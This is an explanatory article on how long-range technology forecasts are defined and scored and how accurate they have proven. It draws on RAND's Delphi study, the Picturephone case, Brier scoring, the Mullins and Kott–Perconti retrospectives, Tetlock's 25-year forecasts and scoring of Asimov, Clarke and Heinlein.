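# The Accuracy of Long-Range Technology Forecasts and Why Outdated Visions Persist

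## What is a long-range technology forecast, and how can it be scored?

A technology forecast states whether a machine, material or technique will exist at some later date, what it will be able to do, or how quickly people will adopt it. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) defines the term similarly, covering everything from a device's invention to its rate of diffusion. A forecast's horizon is the number of years between when it is made and the date it refers to. A long-range forecast has a horizon of ten years or more. Gordon and Helmer's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964), a founding document of the field, dealt with horizons of ten to fifty years.

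Planners can hardly do without such forecasts. As Gordon and Helmer pointed out, governments already planned that far ahead for schools, city rebuilding and weapons, so their plans relied on someone's guess about the distant future, whether or not anyone wrote it down. We can at least check a written guess when its date arrives, but how fair the check is depends on what kind of statement the guess was.

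### Forecasts, scenarios, visions and goals

A forecast is a claim that something will happen, or a probability that it will. A scenario is a story about what might happen, usually one of several, with no claim that it will come true. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Futures Studies* describes scenarios as plausible alternative stories that help people plan for contingencies. A vision is a picture of a future technology and the life around it, often without a date or a probability. A vision becomes outdated when people keep repeating it in its old form after its dates have passed or its assumptions have failed. Futurists also call an outdated vision a "legacy future" or "used future". A goal is something someone intends to bring about.

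A forecast can turn out false and a goal can go unmet, but an undated vision has no deadline by which to judge it. The same sentence can often be read as any of them. In 1969 AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, was preparing to sell Picturephone, a telephone with a camera and a screen about five inches across. Julius Molnar, executive vice president of the company's research arm, Bell Laboratories, introduced it in *The Picture of the Future*, in Bell Laboratories Record. Molnar predicted that before the turn of the century Picturephone would displace the existing means of communication and make many trips unnecessary. Dense cities would then be less needed, and people could "even hope" for an end to the growth of traffic jams. The first claim has a date and reads as a forecast, but a few lines later Molnar moves from "predict" to "hope" and is describing a vision. Because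 Molnar's employer was building the product, an engineer could also take the same words as a target, and a shareholder could take them as a sales estimate.

More careful writers also confuse forecasts with predictions and goals. Gordon and Helmer defined forecasting as mapping possible futures rather than predicting a single one, and they asked experts for the year by which each development had an even chance of happening. For the widespread, socially accepted use of personality-changing drugs, the median answer was 1983. But in their summary chapter on the world of 1984, they wrote that such drugs will be in wide and accepted use, without giving odds. Someone who read only that chapter would not have known that the experts had put the odds close to even. Their space experts agreed closely on dates for the following fifteen years, which Gordon and Helmer attributed to the firm timetable those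 experts expected to keep, so those dates were partly goals.

Forecasts can also change what they describe. One respondent objected that a published probability might make an event more or less likely and so refute itself. Gordon and Helmer answered by letting *f(x)* be the chance of the event once the public has heard a forecast of *x*. If publication has no effect, *f* is constant; if the forecast encourages people to bring the event about, *f* rises with *x*; if it alarms them into preventing it, *f* falls. Provided *f* has no jumps, there is always some value for which *f(x) = x*, and a forecaster who publishes that value will still be correct after the public reacts. This resolves the logical objection but does not remove the temptation to shade a forecast for its effect, which Gordon and Helmer admitted was real.

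### Capability, adoption and consequence

A claim about technology can concern capability (whether something can be done), adoption (whether people use it widely) or consequence (what its use does to society). The videophone, for example, worked decades before people used it widely.

Video calling is nearly a century old. AT&T demonstrated two-way video calls between two buildings in New York in April 1930. In 1936 the German post office opened a public service between Berlin and Leipzig, which callers used from special booths.

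Adoption took much longer. AT&T opened public booths in three American cities in 1964, charging $16 to $27 for three minutes, and launched the office Picturephone in Pittsburgh in 1970. According to Invention & Technology's *Sometimes A Dumb Notion*, company officials predicted 100,000 subscribers by 1975, a million by 1980 and three million by the mid-1980s. A year after the launch, Pittsburgh had 33 sets. In 1973, AT&T gave up trying to market the service nationally. One problem was that a set was useless unless the other party also had one. Smartphones and internet calling removed that obstacle in the 2000s. Pew Research Center found that by 2021, 81% of Americans had talked by video since the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. The historian Andrew Meade McGee, interviewed in *Fifty Years Into "Picturephones," CMU Revamps Original Machine With Modern Twist* (Young, 2020), thinks sudden mass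 adoption often waits for a disruption like the pandemic.

The predicted consequences came last and are still partial. During the pandemic, about ninety years after the New York demonstration, people replaced trips to work meetings and doctors with video calls, roughly as Molnar had described, but dense cities and traffic jams remain.

Molnar predicted the capability late and expected adoption decades too early. He was partly right about the consequences, but they came at a date far outside the forecast. The sceptics did not do well either. The undated article in Invention & Technology, written when internet video was already becoming routine, concluded that most people do not want to see or be seen by the person they are talking to, which was a fair account of the 1970s but a bad forecast.

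Gordon and Helmer had to distinguish feasibility from social acceptance in their questions. After early answers varied widely, they reworded a question on correcting hereditary defects to specify "feasibility (not necessarily acceptance)". Their question on personality drugs was explicitly about social acceptance.

### How forecasting became a profession

Individual writers were the first to make long-range technology forecasts. In *Anticipations* (1901), the novelist H. G. Wells predicted sprawling suburbs by multiplying the time people would tolerate commuting by the speed of future transport. A year later, according to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, Wells called for a systematic study of the future.

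Organised technology forecasting began with the military. In 1945 a committee under the engineer Theodore von Kármán surveyed the technologies of the war for the US Army Air Forces and recommended research. The National Research Council considers that survey, *Toward New Horizons*, arguably the start of modern technology forecasting. The RAND Corporation, a research institute that grew out of an Air Force project, took up the work in the late 1940s. Its researchers knew that when experts meet as a group, one forceful member can sway the rest, the discussion can drift, and people can conform to the majority. To avoid these problems they developed the Delphi survey, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see the group's answers between rounds.

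The 1964 study by Gordon and Helmer made the method famous. They approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire, roughly half of them RAND staff or consultants. There were six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, war prevention and weapons, and each received four questionnaires about two months apart. The science panel worked like this:

1. Members listed inventions that the world urgently needed and that seemed feasible within fifty years. The organisers boiled the lists down to 49 items.
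2. Members gave the probability that each item would arrive in each of several periods. From these the organisers worked out the year by which each member thought the item had a 50% chance, then took the median (the middle answer) and the quartiles (the limits of the middle half of the answers).
3. The organisers reported where the panel agreed and asked dissenters for their reasons. They reworded some items that members seemed to have read in different ways.
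4. Members saw the majority view together with the minority's reasons, and estimated once more.

The panel's median forecast for the personality drugs began at 2050, moved to 2000 and ended at 1983. Before the last round, the panel read a minority argument that research had barely begun and that public hostility would cause delays, but the median still moved earlier. Across all the repeated questions, the typical span between the quartiles shrank to about five-eighths of its original width.

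Agreement of this sort does not show that the forecasts were accurate. Some of it came from clearer wording, some from changes in who was answering, and some from what the organisers called mild social pressure. The final answers still varied widely. The range between the lower and upper quartiles was on average about as long as the time until the predicted date, so for an event expected in twenty years, the middle half of the answers spanned about twenty years. Gordon and Helmer did not claim that the predictions were reliable, only that considered judgments were a better basis for planning than unspoken ones.

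Another RAND analyst, Herman Kahn, turned the scenario into a working method. He wrote out possible courses of a nuclear war to expose what military planners were assuming, and later founded the Hudson Institute, which applied the approach to economies and whole societies. He often started from a "surprise-free" scenario, though he granted that a future without surprises was unlikely. Other RAND staff left to found the Institute for the Future and the Futures Group. Rejeski and Olson describe in *Has Futurism Failed?* how the oil company Shell adopted scenarios in the late 1960s, used them to plan for a break in Middle Eastern supply, and diversified its sources before the 1973 embargo.

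Governments then took up forecasting, though some later cut back. The US Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment to study emerging technologies, but closed it in 1995 on the suspicion that its work leaned left. Norway, Germany, Britain, Finland and dozens of other countries launched national programmes after the Cold War, usually under the name "foresight". By then many practitioners had stopped trying to predict the future and instead explored alternative futures and helped their clients choose among them. The National Research Council even says that a forecast need not be accurate to succeed, so long as it leads to better decisions. This is partly right, since a warning that people heed may never come true. But it also gives forecasters little reason to check how many of their past forecasts were accurate.

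### Scoring a forecast

To be scored, a forecast first needs a resolution criterion, the rule for deciding whether it came true. Gordon and Helmer conceded that many of their questions, perhaps most, were ambiguous. They made one item, about intelligent machines, more specific by asking about a machine that comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150. For the last round, they added that "comprehend" meant being able to respond to questions printed in English. Between those two rounds, the middle half of the answers narrowed from 1985–2025 to 1984–2000. Feedback may have caused part of the narrowing, but the later wording is certainly the one a judge could apply.

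Honest judges can disagree about whether a forecast came true unless they share a criterion. Helmer (1967), in *Prospects of Technological Progress*, called it "virtually certain" that by 2000 portable video telephones would help people everywhere to communicate. AT&T began selling a wireless video telephone in 2000, but it flopped. The forecast is arguably correct if judges score whether the technology existed, but wrong if they score whether people widely adopted it. The criterion must also cover lateness, because a judge who ignores the date could count the forecast as correct today. The forecast of 100,000 Picturephone subscribers by 1975 avoids these disputes because it specifies a number of users and a date.

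The hit rate is the share of scored forecasts judged to have come true under a stated rule. It is easy to understand, but forecasters can inflate it by making safe predictions. Helmer, for example, called both a world population above five billion and a permanent colony on the Moon virtually certain. The population forecast, which was the easier of the two, came true, and the colony forecast did not.

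For this reason, a hit rate means little without a baseline, a simple method to compare the forecaster against. One common baseline is trend extrapolation, which extends a measured series such as cost, speed or population. The population panel in the RAND study expected 5.1 billion people in 2000, and the middle half of its forecasts lay entirely below the curve that the organisers drew by extending past growth. Experts deserve credit for departing from such a curve only if their forecasts land closer to the later census figures. Another baseline estimates the chance of an outcome from how often it occurred in similar past cases, called a reference class. For Picturephone, one might have asked how many earlier communication devices had reached a million users within ten years of launch.

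A forecaster is well calibrated if claims come true about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so about 80% of the claims given an 80% chance should come true. Testing this requires numerical probabilities, which Gordon and Helmer collected by asking three of their panels for the years by which an event had a 50% and a 90% chance of happening. The 90% date was typically 1.8 times as far off, so an event with a 50% chance of happening within ten years had a 90% chance within eighteen. If those panels were well calibrated, about half of the events should have happened by their 50% dates and nine in ten by their 90% dates. Phrases like "virtually certain" and "still very probable", which Helmer used three years later, only allow a weaker test of whether the items in the more confident group came true more often.

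The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, combines confidence and outcome in one number. Take the probability *p* that the forecaster gave to each claim, subtract the outcome *o* (1 if the claim came true, 0 if it did not), square the difference, and average over all *N* claims:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Suppose two forecasters each make ten claims, and five of each forecaster's claims come true. The bold forecaster gives every claim a 90% probability. Each success scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each failure scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, so the average is (5 × 0.01 + 5 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.41. The cautious forecaster gives every claim 50%, so every claim scores 0.25 whether or not it comes true, and so does the average.

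Both forecasters have a hit rate of 50%, which hides how overconfident the bold one was. Someone who knew nothing and answered 50% to every question would have scored better than the bold forecaster. If the ten claims were independent and each had a 90% chance of coming true, five or fewer would come true only about once in 600 tries, so bad luck would be an unlikely explanation. But long-range claims are seldom independent. A cut in the space budget would prevent both mining on the Moon and scheduled flights there, so a long list of failed forecasts may reflect one mistake.

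The cautious forecaster was perfectly calibrated but useless, because the forecasts gave no hint of which five claims would come true. A third person who gave 80% to the five that succeeded and 20% to the five that failed would score 0.04. Of the three, only this person gave advice worth having, although the probabilities were, if anything, too close to 50%.

Forecasts without probabilities, such as Molnar's prediction and AT&T's subscriber targets, have no Brier score. Graders have to use the hit rate instead, with a written rule for what counts as a hit and a baseline for comparison.

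## How accurate have long-range technology forecasts been?

Researchers have graded large collections of long-range technology forecasts only a few times, and the hit rates they report range from 14% to about 76%. Some forecasters were more accurate than others, but much of the spread comes from which forecasts the graders chose and what they counted as correct. An average across the studies would therefore have no clear meaning.

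### The main studies

The best-known list of technology forecasts from the 1960s is in *The Year 2000* (1967), by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute. It contains 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, describes how Richard Albright graded the list in 2002. Eight judges with scientific and industrial backgrounds independently rated every item on a five-point scale. Ratings of 1 (remarkable) and 2 (good) were for predictions that had come true, 3 meant "not yet", 4 meant "just wrong", and 5 meant the judge wondered what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. About 45% of the items averaged 2 or lower, which counted as accurate. Business computing and satellite broadcasts to homes were among the best-rated items, and human hibernation and the use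 of nuclear explosives for mining were among the worst.

Albright's pass mark was strict in that an item failed if seven judges rated it 2 and the eighth rated it 3, an average of 2.125. The judges also differed greatly over how many items had come true, and agreed least on vaguely worded ones, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit".

Other graders compare predicted dates with actual ones. Fye, Charbonneau, Hay and Mullins (2013) counted a forecast as correct if the event happened within 30% of the horizon on either side of the predicted year, so a ten-year forecast could be off by up to three years and still count. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that 38–39% of the forecasts in that study succeeded at horizons up to ten years, but only 14% at eleven years or more. Fye's team had excluded horizons above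 twenty years as outliers, so the 14% applies to forecasts of roughly eleven to twenty years.

Mullins, a member of the team, later applied the same rule to a larger and more varied set in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018). The set contained 769 forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, covering population, the economy, energy, the environment and natural resources as well as technology. Of the 761 forecasts clear enough to grade, researchers established what had happened for 435, usually from at least two sources. The other 300 or so went ungraded for lack of time or evidence. Of the 435, 152 (35%) succeeded. Technology forecasts did slightly better, with 47 of 128 (37%), and economic ones did worst, at 18%.

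The 1964 RAND study by Gordon and Helmer came out near the bottom, but Mullins's table gives inconsistent figures for it. The table lists 11 successes among 61 forecasts, which is 18.0%, but prints a rate of 16.4%. The printed rate equals 10 of 61, which is Mullins's result for forecasts based on expert opinion, a slightly different group that also numbers 61. The percentage is probably the mistake, because the count of 11 fits Mullins's overall total of 152 successes. The row for the 1990 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has a similar error, with 4 successes in 15 printed as 6.7% instead of 26.7%.

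Kott and Perconti's own study produced the highest figure. They collected 81 statements about the military technology of 2020 from a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book, an Army study project and a novel, all published between 1991 and 2000. A statement counted as entirely true if, by 2020, someone anywhere in the world had built the system and had qualified it in tests, put it on sale, or fielded it, even experimentally. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the statements from 0 to 1, with partial credit for those that were half or mostly true. Where the scientists disagreed, Kott and Perconti took the prevailing view and gave extra weight to those who knew the field best.

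The average mark was 0.76. Kott and Perconti also offered two more generous measures. Sixty-six of the 81 statements (81%) earned at least 0.5, and 72 (89%) pointed to an area where research had advanced and was still active. The second is a weak measure of accuracy, because a field can make progress and attract funding for decades without delivering what people forecast. Gordon and Helmer's claim that controlled fusion would be a source of energy by 2000 would have counted as correct by this measure.

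Kott and Perconti also mention a much smaller test at a thirty-year horizon, by Parente and Anderson-Parente (2011). In 1981, forecasters considered 18 possible developments in mental health care and predicted that nine would happen and nine would not. Thirteen of the 18 predictions (72%) were right. Someone tossing a coin would get 13 or more right about one time in twenty, so this is weak evidence of skill.

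| Graders | Forecasts | Horizon | What counted as correct | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations from *The Year 2000* | 33 years | Average rating of 2 or lower from eight judges | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology forecasts from many sources | Up to 10 years | Event within ±30% of the horizon | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology forecasts from many sources | 11 to 20 years | Event within ±30% of the horizon | 14% |
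| Mullins | 435 forecasts, 128 of them on technology | 10 years or more | Event within ±30% of the horizon, or within the forecaster's own range | 35%; technology 37% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 statements on military technology | 20 to 29 years | Working system by 2020, with partial credit | Average mark 0.76 |

### How the scoring rule changes the result

In 1964 Gordon and Helmer wrote that a universal satellite relay system would enhance worldwide communication in 1984. The ±30% rule allows a twenty-year forecast to be off by six years, so this one passes only if the system arrived between 1978 and 1990. Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, achieved global coverage in 1969, fifteen years early, so Mullins scored the forecast as a failure. Under Kott and Perconti's rule it is entirely true, because a working system existed by 1984. Judges using that rule could still have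 given the forecast half a mark if the satellites of 1984 had covered only half the world.

A forecast can also pass the ±30% rule but score zero under Kott and Perconti's. Gordon and Helmer expected primitive artificial life in the laboratory by 2000. Mullins dated its arrival to 2010, when the J. Craig Venter Institute made a self-replicating cell with a synthetic genome. The forecast's horizon was 36 years, so the ±30% rule allowed it to be nearly eleven years late, and it passed. Judges applying Kott and Perconti's rule in 2000 would have given it zero.

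Requiring the right date can greatly lower the measured accuracy of a set of forecasts. Mullins's database contains fourteen forecasts for 1984 from Gordon and Helmer's summary chapter, two of them about population. Three passed the ±30% rule: a world population of 4.3 billion, a falling birth rate, and great advances in anti-submarine warfare. Four others failed because, by Mullins's dates, they came true too early: personality-changing drugs, automated libraries, satellite relay, and rapid mobility in ground warfare. The remaining seven, which included a permanent Moon base, crewed flights past Mars, and teaching machines in general use, had not come true by 1984. The success rate is therefore 3 of 14 (21%) if graders require the right date, and 7 of 14 (50%) if they require only that the forecast had come true by 1984.

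There is a case for each rule. A company that planned for global satellite links in 1984 would have been unprepared when they arrived in 1969, so forecasting a technology too late can be a costly error. But the ±30% rule also led to some strange results. Mullins counted the personality drugs as 23 years early because France had registered lithium, a mood stabiliser, in 1961, three years before Gordon and Helmer published. A grader could equally conclude that Gordon and Helmer meant something other than lithium, or that "widespread and widely accepted" use came much later than the first approval.

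The 50% figure is also easier to compare with what the RAND experts believed, since their median dates were the years by which they gave each event an even chance of happening. If most of the items had median dates close to 1984, as the drugs did, about half should have happened by then if the experts were well calibrated. Fourteen forecasts are too few to show that they were, but the panel's record looks much less dismal at 50% than at 18%.

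*The Year 2000* shows that the choice of forecasts also matters. Albright passed about 45% of 100 items, and Mullins passed 12 of 32 (37.5%). These similar figures do little to confirm each other because they mostly concern different claims. Albright graded the list of innovations, whereas many of Mullins's entries come from later chapters on population and the economy. Mullins failed Kahn and Wiener's forecast of 318 million Americans in 2000, a total the country reached in 2014. He also failed their forecast that gross world product would reach $10.9 trillion by 2000, a level it reached in 1980. He passed their prediction that the world would have fewer than seven billion people in 2000, though few people in 1967 would have learned much from it.

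Selection also explains the gap between the two studies that used the ±30% rule. At horizons of eleven to twenty years, Fye and colleagues found 14% success and Mullins found 33%. The teams overlapped, but they scored different documents. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that funded Mullins's study, picked reports that seemed to involve serious analysis, were written for demanding readers, and reflected some awareness of how hard the task was. Even among those reports, results varied widely. In two NASA reports from the mid-1970s, 34 of 65 forecasts succeeded, nearly three times the RAND rate.

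Kott and Perconti's scoring choices probably helped the forecasters they assessed. They reasonably left out vague statements, but had no way to discount easy ones. They gave "Computers will be widely used on the battlefield", from a book published in 2000, the same credit as a claim about swarms of armed drones. They also counted a forecast as correct if any country had built the system, even if no army had adopted it. This tested capability rather than adoption, so AT&T's Picturephone would have passed. However, they also deleted caveats such as "if sufficient progress is made", which worked against the forecasters by turning some cautious statements into flat predictions.

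### Does accuracy fall with distance?

Mullins found almost the same hit rate at every horizon and concluded that none was more accurate than another. That would be surprising, since there is more time for something unexpected to happen in thirty years than in ten. But the result depends on the ±30% rule, which allows larger errors for longer forecasts. A ten-year forecast has to land within three years of the event, while a thirty-year forecast can miss by nine.

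Mullins's own model of a random guess shows how much this matters. It assumes that the event is equally likely to happen in any of 59 years, which is the longest horizon in the data (36 years) plus the largest error Mullins kept (23 years). For a forecast *t* years ahead, the window covers the predicted year and 0.3*t* years on each side, so the chance that a guess succeeds is

$$p(t) = \frac{1 + 0.6\,t}{59}$$

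This is 7/59, or 12%, at ten years and 38% at 36 years. The last column below shows its average over the horizons in each of Mullins's bands.

| Horizon | Forecasts graded | Hit rate | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 47 | 34% | 12% |
| 11–20 years | 128 | 33% | 17% |
| More than 20 years | 260 | 36% | 31% |

By this estimate, ten-year forecasts did almost three times as well as guessing, while forecasts of more than twenty years barely beat it. The model is crude because it treats all horizons within a band as equally common and suits only forecasts about when something will happen, and many of these forecasts weren't about timing. Still, the table is a good reason not to take Mullins's flat hit rate as proof that distant forecasts are as reliable as near ones.

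The single figure Mullins used for a random guess, 21%, is also too low for this purpose, because it averages over horizons of one to 36 years and the study included no forecast shorter than ten years. The same formula gives 25% for horizons of ten to 36 years.

Mullins's results do not show that expert opinion beat guessing, although Mullins concluded that every forecasting method did. After Mullins removed outliers, 10 of 58 forecasts based on expert opinion (17%) succeeded. Expert opinion was not significantly worse than guessing, but the statistical test could not detect whether a method was better.

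### Early, late and never

Among the forecasts Mullins checked, events that could be dated arrived early about as often as they arrived late. This does not show that long-range forecasters have no bias towards optimism, because the comparison leaves out events without a date. In the main analysis, only 236 of 423 forecasts had a dated event, and most of the remaining 187 had not come true when Mullins checked. The Moon base forecast for 1984, for example, was already more than thirty years late by then but added nothing to the average error.

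The expert forecasts, nearly all of them from RAND, were too cautious about some technologies and far too optimistic about others, which a single average hides. Nineteen had a measurable error, and those events arrived on average about six years earlier than predicted. That average excludes the crewed flights past Mars and nuclear-powered rockets that the same experts expected by 1984, neither of which exists.

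Graders have also paid almost no attention to technologies that nobody predicted. Each study starts from a list of forecasts and checks whether they came true, so a forecaster who names only satellites and computers can score perfectly while missing every other important invention of the period. Kott and Perconti consider this a more serious limitation than any problem with their judges. For an army, failing to foresee an enemy's new weapon can do more harm than preparing for one that never appears.

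### Why the record is hard to learn from

Muehlhauser, who commissioned Mullins's study, was disappointed by how little it and its predecessors could tell him. In 2019 he gave seven reasons in Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*:

1. Forecasters worded many claims too loosely. One forecast from 1964 expected "reliable" weather forecasts between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate a reliable forecast had to be.
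2. Even a precise claim can be hard to check. A 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 and over at about 232 million in 2000. Mullins's researchers found two sources that disagreed, and one of them started counting at 15.
3. Forecasters seldom attached numerical probabilities to their claims.
4. Usually nobody recorded what a simple method, such as extending a trend or polling educated people, would have predicted at the time.
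5. Forecasters had weak incentives to be accurate. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with the most prominent exercises ever went back to score them.
6. When one method outperformed another, researchers could rarely say why, because they had not run a randomised experiment or anything equally good at isolating causes.
7. Past exercises may not resemble the forecasts a reader now has to rely on. Open Philanthropy's staff, for instance, wrote their own forecasts quickly while assessing grants, and often in imprecise terms.

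Muehlhauser especially criticized Mullins for treating almost every forecast as a claim about when something would *first* happen. In 1978, for example, forecasters expected 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 to be in work in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%, which most people would call a fairly good forecast. Mullins marked it wrong because employment had already reached about 55% in 1985, just outside the permitted window. Mullins also marked wrong a 1975 forecast of the antennas NASA would have for deep-space communication in 1985, because the description had already been true in 1972. Muehlhauser advised against drawing major conclusions from the study, though he thought other researchers could usefully regrade its data.

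These objections matter most for comparisons between averages and less for clear individual cases. Under any reasonable rule, there was no Moon base in 1984, and satellites did link the world by then. Wider agreement about wording and scoring would fix some of the problems. The missing baseline is harder to fix, because no one can now poll the educated people of 1964 about what they expected. For claims with a measured history, such as population or computer speed, a researcher can still extend the trend from the data of the time and check whether the forecaster did better than the trend.

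*Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) tested statistical models that predicted advances in technological capabilities, using 19 test years from 2005 to 2023 and 2,393 predictions per model. A simple model used four measures of how each technology's frontier had moved in the past. Comparing it with fuller models showed that adding twenty measures of the products on the market made the predictions worse in most years. Events to which the fuller models gave a high probability also happened less often than predicted. The study scores capabilities year by year, so it provides little direct evidence about forecasts ten or more years ahead.

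Because most of the old forecasts lacked probabilities, people can also disagree about how overconfident the forecasters were. Kahn and Wiener came closer than most to giving a number. They wrote that responsible people could be found who thought each of the 100 innovations had a great likelihood of arriving before 2000, and that they would probably agree with about 90–95% of these estimates. Muehlhauser considers two readings. Kahn and Wiener may have expected 90–95 of the innovations to arrive, or they may have agreed that 90–95 of them were *likely* to arrive, with "likely" meaning perhaps 65% to 90%.

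He favours the reading on which Kahn and Wiener were more confident, because they followed the list with 25 "less likely" possibilities, which they described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That covers odds from 1:5 to 5:1, or probabilities from about 17% to 83%. If they thought all 100 innovations were likelier than those, they must have given each one a probability above 83%. Had they given every item 90%, with 45 of the 100 coming true, their Brier score would have been 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% throughout. Even on the less confident reading, they expected well over half the list to come true, and judges found that less than half did. The list's heading, "very likely", is also hard to reconcile with their statement that the book was not an attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future.

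### Twenty-five-year forecasts with stated probabilities

One rare set of long-range forecasts avoids several of these problems, though it concerns world politics. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent years collecting forecasts with numerical probabilities, most of them for only a few years ahead. In figures that Muehlhauser took from Tetlock's 2005 book, experts' forecasts accounted for about 16% of the variation in outcomes at one to two years, and about 13% at horizons of mostly three to five years. This decline is smaller than readers of Tetlock's early results often believed, since many concluded that expert accuracy falls to chance within about five years.

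Tetlock had also asked a few people to make much longer-range forecasts. Their forecasts about nuclear war run as far as 2097, but by 2022 all their 25-year forecasts about new nuclear powers and national borders could be checked against events. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored them. In 1988 and again in 1997, participants gave the probability that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years, backed by at least one verifiable test. In 1997 they also gave probabilities for 40 possible border changes and secessions. The researchers chose these topics to give forecasters a fair chance. Change was uncommon but not negligible, with 12% of the nuclear events and 23% of the border events taking place within 25 years.

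A breakdown of the Brier score shows where the forecasters succeeded:

$$B = \text{calibration error} + \text{uncertainty} - \text{resolution}$$

A perfectly calibrated forecaster has zero calibration error. Uncertainty depends only on how often the events happened, so it is the same for anyone answering the same questions. Resolution measures how well a forecaster separated the events that happened from those that did not. Someone who knew the overall frequency in advance and gave it as every answer would have zero calibration error and zero resolution, so their score would equal the uncertainty term.

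| Forecasters | Calibration error | Uncertainty | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear: experts | 0.002 | 0.078 | 0.046 | 0.034 |
| Nuclear: non-experts | 0.003 | 0.076 | 0.023 | 0.057 |
| Borders: experts | 0.002 | 0.128 | 0.033 | 0.097 |
| Borders: non-experts | 0.002 | 0.128 | 0.038 | 0.092 |

In forecasts about nuclear weapons, experts and non-experts were about equally well calibrated, but experts were twice as good at picking out the right countries. The experts' error was less than half what it would have been if they had given the overall frequency as every forecast, though no one could have known that frequency in 1988 or 1997. In forecasts about borders, both groups beat the overall frequency by a smaller margin, and experts did no better than non-experts.

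Forecasts got worse with distance. Tetlock and colleagues estimated that the average Brier score rose by 0.002 for each extra year on the nuclear questions and by 0.005 on borders. Part of that rise occurs because more countries change in 25 years than in five, so a forecaster who always says "no change" is wrong more often. Even so, the nuclear experts clearly outperformed both simple baselines at ten and 25 years.

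The evidence is thin, as the researchers admit. Only four of the 13 participants in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997 counted as nuclear experts. Most participants finished the nuclear questions in about an hour. They answered on a scale with steps of ten percentage points, which is too coarse for rare events, and 65% of all answers were zero. Most importantly, the experts' advantage on nuclear weapons depends on only three countries that tested them: India, Pakistan and North Korea. The experts' lead grew when the researchers rescored the forecasts as if Iran had also acquired the bomb before 2022, but it disappeared when they rescored them as if a nuclear war had broken out instead.

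## How well did famous futurists do?

Most of the forecasts in those studies came from panels, think tanks and official reports, but the public is more likely to have heard about the future from popular writers. Two people tried to score such writers' predictions in 2022. Holden Karnofsky (2022), in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, judged the record acceptable, but Dan Luu, a software engineer, found that none of the futurists he could score had got more than about a tenth of their predictions right. They examined different futurists and also disagreed about what counts as a prediction coming true.

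### Three science fiction writers

Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, had often heard the objection that nobody can say anything useful about the distant future. To test it, he hired Arb Research, a small consultancy, to score the forecasts of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" of mid-twentieth-century science fiction. He chose them because he remembered the nickname, and because they were famous for their stories rather than their forecasts. Arb scored only forecasts from their non-fiction.

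Arb's staff gathered 475 files of books, essays and interviews, about a third of what the three men wrote outside fiction. In about eight weeks, they searched the files for predictions and, with hired contractors, marked each one right, wrong, or "ambiguous or near miss". Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb generally assigned them the average time horizon of the same author's dated predictions. Clarke, for example, wrote that surgeons would certainly one day operate on patients a world away. Arb's file sets the deadline at 1997 and marks the claim wrong, commenting that remote surgery is "rare and dodgy", although Clarke gave no deadline and so his claim could not yet have failed.

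To separate safe predictions from bold ones, Arb also rated how far each one departed from what people believed when the author made it:

1. already generally known
2. the consensus among experts
3. speculative, but in line with a trend
4. ahead of the trend, or oddly detailed
5. prescient, with no trend to go on

Karnofsky counted only predictions with horizons of thirty years or more, and left the ambiguous ones and near misses out of the percentages.

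| Predictions that came true | Asimov | Clarke | Heinlein |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 23 of 52 (44%) | 129 of 277 (47%) | 19 of 60 (32%) |
| Only those about what technology could do | 11 of 15 (73%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 14 of 34 (41%) |
| Only those rated 4 or 5 for difficulty | 10 of 21 (48%) | 14 of 24 (58%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |
| About technology, rated 4 or 5, and dated | 5 of 6 (83%) | 6 of 11 (55%) | 0 of 1 |
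| Ambiguous or near miss, not counted above | 14 | 48 | 7 |

Asimov's best-known predictions come from 1964 and describe 2014. He wrote that only uncrewed ships would have landed on Mars by then, though a crewed expedition would be "in the works". He also expected people to use telephone screens to see callers, study documents and read books. Both predictions were right. He was wrong that ground vehicles would increasingly travel a foot or two above the road, and that visitors to a 2014 World's Fair, which never took place, would watch ballet shown in a slowly turning cube of three-dimensional television.

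Karnofsky found Asimov impressive, Clarke solid if hard to judge, and Heinlein bad. Heinlein predicted a lot of extravagant space travel, and many of his correct predictions ruled out things that are probably impossible, such as time travel. He also wrote in one place that people would probably still be looking for a cure for the common cold, and in another that medicine would have conquered it. Karnofsky judged that the three had done "fine" overall, about as well as one would expect of a thoughtful person trying something without much effort. He admitted that he had no clear benchmark for "fine" and that others could disagree after reading the same predictions.

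The difficulty ratings were the closest thing he had to a baseline, but a weak one. If they measured difficulty, the predictions rated 4 or 5 should have failed more often than the rest. Heinlein's did, but Asimov's difficult predictions came true 48% of the time against 42% for his easier ones, and Clarke's 58% against 45%. There were few enough predictions that luck could explain this. Hindsight could too, since a grader who knows that a prediction came true may be more likely to rate it as difficult.

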